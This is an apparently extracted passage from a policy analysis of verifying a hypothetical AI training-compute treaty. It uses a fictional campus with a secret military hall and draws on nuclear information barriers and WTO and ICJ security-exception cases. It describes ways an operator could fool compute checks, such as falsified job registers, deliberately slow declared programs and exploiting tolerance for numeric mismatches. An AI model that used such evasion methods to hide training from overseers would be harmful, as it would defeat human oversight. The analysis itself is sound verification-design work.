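The state that owned the plutonium worried that the device might store or transmit the secret readings, and the inspectors worried that a hidden switch might turn the light green for an empty container. To reassure the owner, the designers shielded the electronics, kept secret readings out of permanent memory and had the device shut down if anyone opened it during a measurement. To gain confidence in the device, the inspectors could test it on plutonium whose properties were not secret. They could also choose at random between identical copies, using one and taking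 another apart, but they could not take apart the one they had used, because it might have retained something secret.

American laboratories demonstrated working prototypes, and in September 2002 the three partners declared the work finished, but neither country ever put plutonium under the system. The governments that had started the project had left office, their successors showed little interest, and the partners had not settled how long the monitoring would last or who would pay. Russian and American laboratories demonstrated another device of this type at Sarov, Russia, in 2009, which suggests that the technical obstacles were smaller than the political ones.

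An information barrier for AI would be harder to build than the nuclear one. A government cannot change the energies of plutonium's gamma rays, but a data centre operator writes its own software and can make one job look like another. The nuclear device also measured an object in front of it, while the panel at Kestrel would be examining jobs that ended weeks earlier.

### Checks on a secret workload

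Researchers have proposed several ways to check what chips have computed without publishing the code. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two that suit Hall 4: network taps and re-running declared jobs. Both need a computer that the two sides trust.

A network tap sits on the cables between chips and copies the data passing through them. Both governments would examine the design and the finished devices before installation. The operator would declare each job, with its code and data, and the trusted computer would work out what traffic that job should produce. It would then compare the expected traffic with a sample of what the tap had recorded and release only whether the two matched.

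Taps between servers would miss a job that ran entirely inside one server, but this matters little for the Kestrel threshold, because a server with eight H100 chips would need about ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP at the 40 per cent rate. A faster run must send data over the links between servers, unless someone carries the data by hand.

Re-running can also check past jobs, if the operator kept the right records. It would go roughly like this:

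1. While a job runs, the operator saves its state at regular intervals and sends the treaty organisation a digital fingerprint of each saved file. The fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the file, but nobody can work out the contents from it.
2. The panel picks stretches of computing at random from the register of jobs.
3. The operator loads the saved files, code and data for those stretches into the trusted computer, which confirms that they match the fingerprints.
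4. The computer runs each stretch again and compares the result with the next saved state.
5. The panel adds up the chip-hours of the verified jobs and compares the total with the hall's capacity and power use.

Without the early fingerprints, the operator could run harmless jobs in April and present them as the work it did in March.

A forbidden run that took place entirely in Hall 4 would have used about 27 per cent of the hall's chip-hours. If the operator had covered it with false entries, and the panel picked stretches in proportion to their chip-hours, eight stretches would have a 92 per cent chance of including a false one. If the chips had run at full speed, the false entries would cover only 11 per cent of the chip-hours, and the panel would need 20 stretches for a 90 per cent chance. Checking 20 stretches of 100 chip-hours each would take a trusted computer with 64 chips about 31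 hours.

The panel may pick a false entry and still fail to recognise it. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order get slightly different results, so the panel has to tolerate small mismatches, which a cheat could exploit. An operator could also declare a deliberately slow program, run a faster version and use the time saved for secret training. Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems includes detecting code and data designed to fool a re-run and estimating how efficiently a job should run.

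For the trusted computer, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes a mutually verified data centre, which can run computations for both sides without revealing the inputs. At Kestrel it could be one sealed room on the campus. Engineers from both states would choose the chips from a larger batch, take some apart and install the rest. They would read all the software and guard the room together. Hall 4's staff would load the secret files, and the only connection out of the room would carry the agreed answer. Afterwards the two sides would destroy the memory, because neither would let the other take it away.

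| Method | What it can prove about Hall 4 | What it leaks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network taps | That traffic between servers matches the declared jobs, from the day of installation | When and how hard the chips exchange data; if the tap fails, possibly weights and training data | Neither suitable taps nor the analysis of their data is ready |
| Re-running declared jobs | That sampled entries in the register are true; with a full count of chip-hours, that too few remain for a forbidden run | The number and length of jobs; everything in the sample if the trusted computer is insecure | The steps are known, but a determined cheat might fool them |
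| Mutually verified data centre | Nothing by itself; it lets both sides believe the result of the other two checks | Only the agreed answer, if it works | Needs construction and years of work on security |

Even yes-or-no answers can together reveal secret information. Each answer to a question such as "Did the hall use more than a million chip-hours on satellite images?" can halve the range of possible figures, so 20 well-chosen questions could narrow the range to about a millionth of its original size. The treaty should therefore set the wording of the questions in advance and limit how often a state can ask them.

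None of these methods was ready for use on a military site when the researchers wrote. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. Their estimate is meant to cover a hall like Hall 4, since they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one device, a secure processor beside each AI chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory. They thought engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. These forecasts are not fully independent, since Scher also contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage contributed to both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues.

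The Kestrel threshold may also be too low for some of these methods. Baker and colleagues aimed to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Even 2,000 chips running for two months at the 40 per cent rate would carry out about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the threshold. A run just above the threshold could fall within a power meter's margin of error.

For the disputed days in March, the panel would depend on whatever records the operator had kept. It could also question Hall 4's engineers separately and look for contradictions. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple, but uncertain because they depend on how well people lie. If the records were incomplete and the engineers gave consistent accounts, the panel should probably answer "not established" to both parts of the question.

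### The neutral expert on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty shows what can happen to a technical panel when the parties dispute its role. The treaty lets India build hydroelectric plants on three rivers that flow into Pakistan, but limits the plants' design. It sends certain technical "differences" to a neutral expert and wider "disputes" to a court of arbitration.

The system worked in India and Pakistan's dispute over the Baglihar dam. The World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, in May 2005, and he ruled in February 2007. He accepted most of the design but required India to store less water, lower the dam wall and raise the intakes. Both governments accepted the decision, and no court was considering the same questions.

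The current case concerns the Kishenganga and Ratle plants. According to Hindustan Times' *Muddied legal waters of the Indus Treaty*, Pakistan first asked for a neutral expert, then withdrew the request and took its objections to arbitration in August 2016. India asked for a neutral expert that October. The World Bank feared contradictory outcomes and paused both appointments. In 2022 it went ahead with both but warned that two concurrent processes posed "practical and legal challenges" (Khan (2026), in *The river in between*).

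The expert, Michel Lino, is a French dam engineer whose remit resembles the one proposed for Kestrel's panel. For each plant, he must decide whether the turbine intakes, low outlets, spillways and the volume of water India can store for power generation meet the treaty's criteria. For Ratle, he must also decide whether the dam wall rises too far above the water. He can rule on his own competence, and if a question falls outside it, he must inform the two countries' joint commission that it should be treated as a dispute (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Neutral Expert Issues Decision on Certain Issues Pertaining to his Competence* (2025)).

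The parallel court has five members, from Australia, Belgium, Jordan and the United States, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Concludes Its Hearing* (2026). The treaty provides for seven, but India did not appoint its two. India argues that the treaty does not allow two proceedings on the same engineering questions and suspends the steps towards arbitration while an expert considers them. It therefore holds that Pakistan cannot turn a technical objection into a legal one by relabelling it. The court unanimously rejected India's objections in July 2023, as The Express Tribune's *Pakistan welcomes Court of Arbitration Award affirming IWT rights* reports.

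Pakistan told Lino that the questions were wholly or largely legal and asked him at least to wait for the court. He refused in January 2025. He reasoned that the questions were within his remit even if he had to interpret the treaty to answer them, and that the court's work on overlapping matters did not affect his competence. India said that his decision "upholds and vindicates" its position (The Tribune's *India welcomes neutral expert's decision on Indus Waters Treaty dispute* (2025)).

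Three months later, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and placed the treaty "in abeyance". India then asked Lino to suspend the case, which India had brought. He refused in June 2025 because agreeing would have let one party decide when the proceedings stopped and resumed. India withdrew, and in November he held a five-day meeting in Vienna with only Pakistan present, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Developments since the Issuance of the Decision on Competence* (2026).

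Construction at Ratle continued in the meantime. Pakistan had asked Lino to seek a promise from India not to pour concrete for the spillway until after his next site visit. He concluded in April 2025 that he had no power to require one, though he warned that India might have to alter finished work if he ruled against the design. He also asked India for an updated construction schedule, which it had not supplied by January 2026.

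On 31 August 2026 the court held that the treaty remained in force. It prohibited India from raising the dam wall and power intake above certain levels until 90 days after Lino's final decision, due in July 2027 (Latif (2026), *India remains bound by and must observe Indus Waters Treaty with Pakistan*). India replied that the court had "no jurisdiction whatsoever" over its sovereign decisions, and in late September it was still calling the court "illegally constituted" (The Tribune, *India rejects Pakistan’s attempt to project Indus Waters Treaty arbitration as valid*). Ranjan notes in *India and Pakistan’s water treaty was active for more than six decades* that the court cannot compel India to comply and that India has sped up work on its river projects.

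### When the parties dispute which body is competent

If Lino keeps to his timetable, India will have waited almost eleven years for an answer to the questions it raised in October 2016. The World Bank's pause accounts for six of those years. Kestrel's operator could delete its logs on the first day of such a pause, so the official who appoints the panel should not be able to delay the appointment on the grounds that another body might also claim the case.

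The overlap has also affected Lino's work. In May 2026 the court issued an award on the maximum volume of water that such plants may store, which is one of the subjects before him (Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Court of Arbitration Renders Award Concerning Maximum Pondage* (2026)). He had already moved a deadline and a meeting after Pakistan asked for time to take the award into account. If he follows the award, India can say that an illegal court influenced him. If he departs from it, the two governments will have contradictory rulings to choose from. Meanwhile, the power to limit construction lies with the court, which India does not recognise.

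Clearer rules would have saved the first six years and removed India's best legal argument against the later rulings, but they would not have prevented all of this. A government can leave a process even if nobody doubts the panel's competence. India stopped cooperating with an expert it had asked for, after a ruling it had welcomed, because of an attack unrelated to dams.

At Kestrel, the same dispute could begin when the rival asks the panel about a training run and the government replies that the real issue is the security designation, which only arbitrators can judge. The treaty could let the panel decide within two days whether it has jurisdiction, and forbid the panel and the arbitrators to wait for each other. The arbitrators would have to accept the panel's operation count, and the panel would have to accept the arbitrators' interpretation of terms such as "training".

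If the arbitrators had not yet ruled on a term, the panel could give one answer for each reading of it. Lino rejected a similar approach in December 2025, when Pakistan asked him to judge parts of the Ratle design using an assumed water level. He thought the parts of a dam were too closely connected to assess separately. Operation counts are simpler, because the panel can report the total with and without the disputed operations.

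## Arbitration and courts

The panel's count would not settle whether the treaty let the government close the campus. The two states could take that legal question to arbitrators they appoint for that dispute alone, or to a standing court such as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague.

### Consent to a ruling

An international tribunal has power over a state only if that state has agreed to it. A state can agree in advance, usually through a treaty clause, or after the dispute has begun, which is rare. Djibouti sued France at the ICJ in January 2006 without any earlier agreement that covered the case, and France accepted the court's jurisdiction that July. Kestrel's government would have little to gain from doing the same, so the rival's chances of having its case heard depend on what the two states wrote into the treaty.

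The Chemical Weapons Convention does not give states a right to sue each other. Under Article XIV (reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Settlement of Disputes*), states in a dispute must consult each other, and they can go to the ICJ only "by mutual consent". The Executive Council can offer to mediate, urge the states to start a process they choose and recommend a time limit. The council and the conference of members can each ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question, with the UN General Assembly's authorisation. An advisory opinion is not binding, but no single state can veto it. Under a similar clause, Kestrel's rival could lobby the council to ask whether a "facility" means one hall or a whole campus.

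Article XIV also does not affect the inspection procedure in Article IX, so disputing the convention's meaning does not give a government the right to delay inspectors until a court rules.

Most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspection agreements with states follow a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Paragraph 22 lets either side demand arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair. If one side has not named its arbitrator within 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one, so a state cannot block the tribunal by doing nothing. Decisions need two votes out of three and bind both sides.

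Arbitrators cannot hear the most important disputes. Under paragraph 19, the agency's board can find that inspectors are "not able to verify" that a state has kept nuclear material out of weapons. The board must give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it, but the state cannot challenge the finding, or the board's response to it, in arbitration. Under paragraph 18, the board can also demand urgent action from a state while a legal dispute is pending. Fisher and Mayhew (2023), in *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration Under Safeguards Agreements*, explain that the negotiators did not want arbitration to weaken the board's power to judge non-compliance.

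According to Fisher and Mayhew, nobody has ever used the arbitration clauses. The agency has reported six states to the Security Council (Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Iran, Libya and Syria), and the exclusion would have kept all six out of arbitration. They suggest that arbitration might suit a lesser dispute, such as one over prolonged obstruction of inspectors, but warn that the agency would lose credibility if it brought a case and lost.

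If the Kestrel treaty copied this division, arbitrators could decide what the exemption covers, but they could not overturn a council finding that nobody had been able to verify Hall 4. The rival could not bring the case itself, because almost all these nuclear agreements have only two parties, the agency and the inspected state. Leaving the case to the treaty organisation would make it look less like a feud between two governments, but the organisation might be too cautious to bring it.

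The nuclear model also has a procedure for secret military work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. Under paragraph 14, a state can take nuclear material out of inspection for such a use if it declares that it will not make weapons with the material. The agency must agree to the timing and reporting and must know the total quantity and composition of the material, but it does not approve the military activity or learn its secrets. No state had used this procedure when Australia and Brazil, which both want nuclear-powered submarines, began to discuss it with the agency. Hall 4's equivalent would be a declaration that the hall stays below the threshold, along with a count of its chips. The weakness is that inspectors could not check the declaration in a closed hall, just as they cannot check it while nuclear material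 is on a submarine.

### Military activities at sea

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea requires its members to accept binding settlement of most disputes. Under Article 298, a state can opt out for certain categories of dispute by written declaration, according to the United Nations' *Declarations and statements*. One category is "disputes concerning military activities".

Russia and Ukraine had both opted out for that category before their dispute over a clash near Crimea. On 25 November 2018, three Ukrainian navy vessels tried to reach the Sea of Azov through the Kerch Strait but turned back. Russian coast guard ships chased them, fired on one and seized all three. Russia detained the 24 servicemen from the vessels for more than nine months and prosecuted them for illegally crossing its border. Ukraine began arbitration in April 2019.

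Russia argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the clash had involved warships, armed force and military helicopters. Ukraine replied that arresting and prosecuting people is police work, whoever does it. According to the award from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, Russia also pointed out that Ukraine had described the clash as military to several international bodies, while Ukraine noted that Russia had always justified the arrests under its criminal code.

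Russia first lost this argument at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, where Ukraine had sought an urgent order to release the ships and crews (Mondaq's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea Prescribes Provisional Measures*). By 19 votes to 1, the judges found that the arrests looked like law enforcement. They based the distinction between military activity and law enforcement on an "objective evaluation" of what the two sides had done, not just on whether naval vessels took part.

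The arbitrators gave a more mixed answer in June 2022, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Award on the Preliminary Objections of the Russian Federation* (2022). They held that the confrontation was a military activity, and therefore outside their jurisdiction, until some time after the Ukrainian ships had left their anchorage. Events after the arrests were not military activities, so the arbitrators could judge the detention and the prosecutions. They postponed deciding exactly when the military phase had ended. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Dispute Concerning the Detention of Ukrainian Naval Vessels and Servicemen* still lists the case as pending.

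A tribunal could divide the Kestrel campus in the same way and treat only Hall 4 as military. It might also hold the government to its earlier statements. In 2016, the tribunal in the South China Sea case declined to treat China's construction of artificial islands as military because China had insisted that the work was civilian. If the developer's brochures and the government's planning documents describe Halls 1 to 3 as a commercial data centre, the government will struggle to argue that they are a military site.

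A state that opts out also can't sue others over the same kind of dispute. In October 2012, Argentina withdrew its exception for military activities by government vessels, according to ITLOS's *Declarations made by States Parties under Article 298*. Ghana had detained an Argentine navy training ship earlier that month, and Argentina wanted to sue.

The United States has never joined the convention. The Senate's proposed terms for joining, which the website UNCLOS Debate reproduces, would give each state "the exclusive right to determine" whether its own activities are military, with no review. Under those terms, Russia could have ended Ukraine's case by calling the arrests military.

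### Three standards of review

Once a tribunal has jurisdiction, it must decide how closely to examine a security claim. It can apply one of three standards:

- **No review:** the tribunal accepts the claim as soon as the state makes it.
- **Good-faith review:** the tribunal checks that the state is acting honestly and that its measure has a plausible link to a security interest.
- **Full review:** the tribunal decides for itself whether the measure was necessary.

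The choice depends largely on the treaty's wording. A self-judging clause is an exception that lets the state using it claim to be the only judge of whether it applies. It usually contains a phrase such as "which it considers necessary".

The ICJ applied full review in Nicaragua v. United States in 1986. The United States had mined Nicaragua's harbours, attacked its ports and oil installations, and imposed a trade embargo. The two countries' 1956 friendship treaty allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. Because the treaty did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade does, the judges assessed necessity themselves. They found that neither the mining, the attacks nor the embargo was necessary.

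In Djibouti v. France, the clause did include the word "considers". A 1986 convention allowed France to refuse legal assistance if it considered that helping was likely to harm its security or other essential interests. Djibouti wanted the French court file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead there in 1995. The file contained intelligence documents, and a French investigating judge refused to release it. The ICJ held in 2008 that France had very wide discretion but had to use it in good faith. It accepted the investigating judge's reasons, but found that France had broken a separate article of the convention by not giving those reasons to Djibouti.

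A duty to give reasons would help Kestrel's rival even if the arbitrators deferred to the government on everything else. The government would have to commit to an explanation, which the rival could compare with the power readings and the government's later statements.

Two cases against India show how much small differences in treaty wording can matter. In 2011, India cancelled a contract giving the company Devas the use of satellite spectrum, partly because India's armed forces wanted the spectrum. Investors from Mauritius and Germany sued under separate treaties. The Mauritian treaty protected action "directed to" essential security, while the German one protected restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for it. The tribunal in the Mauritian case attributed 60 per cent of the cancellation to security and reduced the damages, according to White & Case's *National security implications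 in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*. The tribunal in the German case rejected the security defence. The wording probably explains part of the difference, although different arbitrators might have disagreed even under the same wording.

### Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods

The most detailed ruling on a self-judging clause comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2016, Russia stopped Ukrainian trucks and trains from taking the direct route across its territory to Central Asia. The restrictions affected goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen 2021, *Separating the political from the economic*). Ukraine complained to the WTO that September. Russia relied on Article XXI(b) of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, under which a member may take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The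 action must also concern nuclear materials, concern arms traffic and military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations", which was the ground Russia invoked.

The agreement dates from 1947, but no WTO panel had interpreted this article before, according to the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025). Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction once a member invoked the article. The United States, a third party, sought almost the same result. It accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal criteria exist for judging what a state considers essential to its security.

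In *Russia* (2019), the WTO panel first addressed its power to decide its own jurisdiction, which every international tribunal has. It then asked whether the words "which it considers" cover only whether the action is necessary, or also what the state's security interests are, or even whether one of the three headings applies.

The panel rejected the broadest reading because the three headings limit a member's discretion and would be pointless if each member could decide for itself whether it had met them. The panel also thought that war is an objective fact, and that an "other emergency" must be a fact of the same kind. It defined such an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political or economic disputes do not count unless they give rise to interests in defence, military affairs or public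 order. The panel found support in the negotiating history, in which an American delegate warned in 1947 against an exception so broad that countries could pass off commercial measures as security measures.

The panel divided the work between itself and Russia as follows:

| Part of the exception | Who judged it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an emergency existed | The panel | Objective facts |
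| Whether Russia acted during it | The panel | A comparison of dates |
| What Russia's essential security interests were | Russia | Good faith, and enough detail to show that the claim was genuine |
| Whether the restrictions could protect those interests | The panel | The link must not be implausible |
| Whether the restrictions were necessary | Russia | None |

The further an emergency is from armed conflict, the more precisely a state must explain its security interests. Russia had described the emergency only in general terms, but the panel accepted this because the conflict with Ukraine since 2014 was so close to war. It also found that the restrictions were not too remote from the conflict for the link to be plausible.

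Russia therefore won the case, although the panel rejected its argument that nobody could review its claim. Mayer Brown (2019) calls the plausibility test "relatively lax". *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a case note in the American Journal of International Law, says it is unusual for a WTO panel to find no breach at all. WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, more than two and a half years after Ukraine's complaint.

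A state can fail even a lax test, as Saudi Arabia did before a WTO panel in 2020. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* notes that Saudi Arabia had also relied on a self-judging reading. The country had cut ties with Qatar in 2017, and a pirate channel called beoutQ was broadcasting sports coverage that belonged to the Qatari company beIN. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that Saudi Arabia could plausibly protect its security by stopping its lawyers from dealing with beIN. But it saw no plausible link between security and the failure to prosecute beoutQ, whose piracy also harmed rights holders from other countries.

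### The American steel and aluminium tariffs

In March 2018, the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, arguing that cheap imports were weakening industries that its armed forces need. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs at the WTO, and on 9 December 2022 panels ruled for all four. The panels held that the security exception was not wholly self-judging and that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency in international relations, as the exception required. Because this objective condition was not met, they did not need to examine whether the tariffs were necessary. Later that month, another panel rejected the United States' use of a security exception to justify its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong.

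The US Trade Representative's office replied that WTO panels have no authority to review national security claims, that the United States had held this position for more than 70 years, and that the tariffs would stay. In January 2023, the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members because the United States had been blocking appointments. WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so the rulings are not binding.

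The appeals were still undecided in 2026, and the United States had meanwhile raised both tariffs to 50 per cent for most countries. A separate dispute concerns AI chips. China complained to the WTO in December 2022 about American limits on advanced chip exports. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for WTO dispute settlement, and the complaint has not led to a ruling.

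Companies are also using investment treaties to challenge governments' security claims. According to White & Case, Huawei is seeking damages from Sweden for its exclusion from the 5G network. The Chinese owner of the chipmaker Nexperia has given the Netherlands notice of a dispute, and the camera maker Hikvision has threatened to bring a claim against Canada. If foreign investors owned part of Kestrel's developer, they might sue the government over restrictions on the campus. But they would be seeking money, which a tribunal could award without opening any of the campus's halls to inspection.

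The steel cases show that procedure matters as much as wording in an AI treaty. A treaty that allows appeals must prevent any one government from leaving the appeal body empty. The rule in the nuclear agreements, under which the ICJ's president fills a vacant seat, would do this.

### Secret evidence

Whichever standard the arbitrators apply, they need some evidence about Hall 4, and most of it is secret. The trade agreement doesn't help, because Article XXI(a) lets a member withhold any information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Under such a clause, a government could invoke the exemption and then withhold the evidence that it applies.

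The ICJ faced a state's refusal to disclose secret evidence in its first case. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. Britain sued Albania, which argued that the ships had come to intimidate it and that their passage was therefore unlawful. The judges asked to see the ships' orders, but Britain refused, citing naval secrecy. In its 1949 judgment, the court drew no conclusion from the refusal. It judged the passage by how the ships had behaved, noting for example that their guns were in the normal position, and found it lawful.

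Albania said it knew nothing of the mines, and Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. The court held that a state in Britain's position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the area and reported that Albanian lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The court concluded that Albania must have known, and held it responsible.

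Kestrel's rival is in a similar position, because the government controls all the direct evidence about Hall 4. The rival could ask the arbitrators to give more weight to infrared images, chip sales and power readings, but it should not expect them to treat secrecy itself as proof. The ICJ was cautious again in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia had blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes on security grounds, and the court declined Bosnia's request to order Serbia to produce the full text.

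The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a stricter position. While trying Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, it ordered Croatia to hand over military documents, and Croatia claimed a right to withhold them for national security. In October 1997, the appeals judges ruled that states had no such general right, because they could otherwise withhold the documents that decided a trial. To protect sensitive material, they proposed that a single judge could read the documents in a closed hearing, with only the state present and no transcript. The state could black out irrelevant passages and get the documents back. In exceptional cases, a minister could explain in a signed statement why even that judge should not see a document.

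The tribunal could not force Croatia to comply, and many of the documents stayed secret. In March 2000, the judges sentenced Blaškić to 45 years in prison. By then, a new Croatian government was opening the archives, and the documents cast doubt on much of the case against him. In 2004, the appeals judges overturned most of the convictions and reduced the sentence to nine years. Ruling without the secret documents can therefore be unfair to the accused as well as the accuser. If Hall 4 is used only for permitted work, its government has an interest in finding a safe way to prove it.

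Article 72 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, sets out a more gradual procedure. The state and the court must first look for a compromise, such as a narrower request, another source, a summary or a closed hearing. If they find none, the state must give specific reasons for its refusal, unless the reasons would reveal the secret. When a state refuses a request for cooperation on national security grounds, the court cannot force it to disclose the evidence. The court can, however, report a state that is breaking its obligations and draw an inference about what the evidence would have proved or disproved.

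When a government refuses to show arbitrators its evidence for a designation, how much the refusal proves depends on how often an honest government would also refuse. Suppose the arbitrators start with a 30 per cent suspicion that the designation is a sham. If 95 per cent of governments with a sham designation would refuse, and 60 per cent of those with a genuine one would too, a refusal should raise the suspicion only to about 40 per cent. If the arbitrators offer a secure hearing before one judge, and only 20 per cent of honest governments would still refuse while the 95 per cent figure stays the same, a refusal should raise it to about 67 per cent. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why a tribunal should offer good protection for secrets before it holds a refusal against a government.

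At Kestrel, the technical panel would count the operations. The arbitrators would need only enough evidence to tell who uses each hall and for what, and would not need to read the military code. In a guarded room on the campus, one arbitrator could read the defence contract, the list of people with access to Hall 4 and a plan of the hall's network links.

### Kestrel under the three standards

If the treaty allows no review, the designation of the whole campus stands. The arbitrators could check little more than whether the government had met the formal requirements. The developer could train any model it liked in Halls 1 to 3, and the rival could not get a ruling that inspectors must be allowed in.

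Hall 4 would easily pass good-faith review, because there is a defence contract and keeping foreign engineers away from military work has an obvious link to security. The other halls are harder to predict. A panel as lenient as the one in Russia's case might let the government keep inspectors out of the shared substation, where they could read Hall 4's load. But the need to hide that load is no reason to keep them out of a hall full of commercial servers. As in the Saudi case, the arbitrators could accept one restriction and reject another. They would also check when the government designated Halls 1 to 3. If it did so only after the rival asked about the power readings, it would have trouble showing good faith.

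Under full review, the arbitrators would ask whether the government could protect its secrets in a less restrictive way. For Halls 1 to 3 it could, by covering Hall 4's meter and escorting the inspectors, so the designation of those halls would fail. Even in Hall 4, a complete ban on entry would be hard to defend, because the British trials found that inspectors can have some form of access to any building. But the arbitrators would have to weigh military risks they understand less well than the government does. If they underestimated one, a foreign intelligence service might benefit.

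The table shows two illustrative wordings of the exemption. Article 4 is the Kestrel treaty's ban on training runs above the threshold.

| Subject | Self-judging clause | Reviewable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A party may exempt any facility if it considers this necessary for its security. | A party may designate a hall, or another physically separate part of a facility, that it uses exclusively for military or intelligence work. |
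| Effect | Inspectors shall not enter an exempt facility. | The designation limits how inspectors examine the hall. It does not permit a training run that Article 4 forbids. |
| Review | The party's decision is final, and no council, panel or tribunal may review it. | The tribunal decides for itself how the party uses the hall. It accepts the party's view of what must stay secret if the party acts in good faith and gives a plausible reason. |
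| Evidence | A party need not disclose anything that it considers sensitive. | A party may show secret evidence to one arbitrator in a closed hearing. If it refuses, the tribunal may infer that the evidence would not support the designation. |

The sentence on review is the most important part of the self-judging clause. Without it, the word "considers" would probably still allow good-faith review, as it did in the cases involving France and Russia. Negotiators who want no review at all have to say so in the treaty, and other governments will then see what they are agreeing to.

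Under the reviewable clause, the arbitrators would apply full review to the use of the hall, which they can establish from contracts and access lists. They would apply good-faith review to the need for secrecy, because the government knows more about it. The word "exclusively", which the European Union's AI Act also uses in its exemption, would keep Halls 1 to 3 outside the exemption.

### Would the most powerful states accept review?

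Negotiators have good reason to doubt that the major powers would accept binding rulings on national security. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only Britain still accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction, and with reservations. France withdrew its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests. The United States stopped taking part in Nicaragua's case in January 1985, after losing on jurisdiction, and later that year announced it was ending its general acceptance. Britain, China, France and Russia belong to the law of the sea convention, but all four have opted out of binding rulings on military activities.

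An AI treaty depends on the United States and China more than most treaties depend on any two members. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped AI development, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. A negotiator could reasonably conclude that a treaty that includes both countries but has an unreviewable exemption is better than a strict one without them.

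If nobody can review the exemption, a government can use it to withdraw any data centre from inspection, including the ones that worry its rivals most. The treaty would then bind only states that chose not to use the exemption. Other states might exempt their own sites in response, even if they had meant to comply.

Restraint in using a security exception would be much less reliable under an AI treaty than it has been in trade. The trade exception went without a ruling for some seventy years, yet governments did not use it to escape all their obligations. They had reason to hold back, because a tariff is public and the countries it hurts can answer with tariffs of their own. A forbidden training run is secret, and Hall 4 could finish one in two and a half days, so rivals might never know they had something to retaliate against.

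Treaty text could narrow the gap between the two sides even if they still disagree on principle. A powerful state mainly wants to stop foreign judges from ordering it to reveal military secrets, while its rivals mainly want to stop it from using secrecy to excuse a forbidden training run. Negotiators could let each government make the final decision on what inspectors see in a genuinely military hall, as long as the training threshold still applies there. They could also copy the nuclear safeguards rule that excludes the IAEA board's findings from arbitration. Kestrel's government could then keep Hall 4 closed indefinitely, but no tribunal could stop the council from finding that the hall remained unverified.

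## Computing during the dispute, refusal of access and remedies

Inspections, technical panels and arbitration take time, and Kestrel's chips can keep computing until somebody stops them. At 40 per cent of full speed, each chip carries out about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 2.4 × 10^19 for all 60,000 together. The table shows how much training the operator could do during delays of different lengths. The last two columns compare the total with the Kestrel threshold and with one a hundred times higher.

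| Delay | Operations on the whole campus | Against 10^24 FLOP | Against 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (access under the MIRI draft) | 2 × 10^24 | 2 times | 2% |
| 108 hours (access under the Chemical Weapons Convention) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 times | 9% |
| 24 days (the Iran deal) | 5 × 10^25 | 50 times | 50% |
| 2 years (a trade case) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1,500 times | 15 times |

The campus needs about 12 hours to pass 10^24 FLOP, so even a 24-hour delay is too long to stop a run that begins when the council calls for an inspection. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the campus would need 48 days, and inspectors who arrived on the last day allowed under the Iran deal would find the run half finished. But a campus with ten times as many chips would pass 10^26 FLOP in five days.

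Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms achieve more with each operation. For models that existed before the agreement, their draft bans further training that uses more than 10^23 FLOP, a limit Kestrel could pass in 70 minutes. No inspector could arrive in time to enforce it, so the treaty would have to rely on monitoring equipment already in place, or on restrictions that apply as soon as a dispute begins. A higher threshold would give inspectors more time, but it would also permit much larger training runs.

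The run suspected by Kestrel's rival ended in March, so the rival would lose evidence with further delay, and the operator may already have the finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as new training, which requires more invasive checks.

### Interim measures

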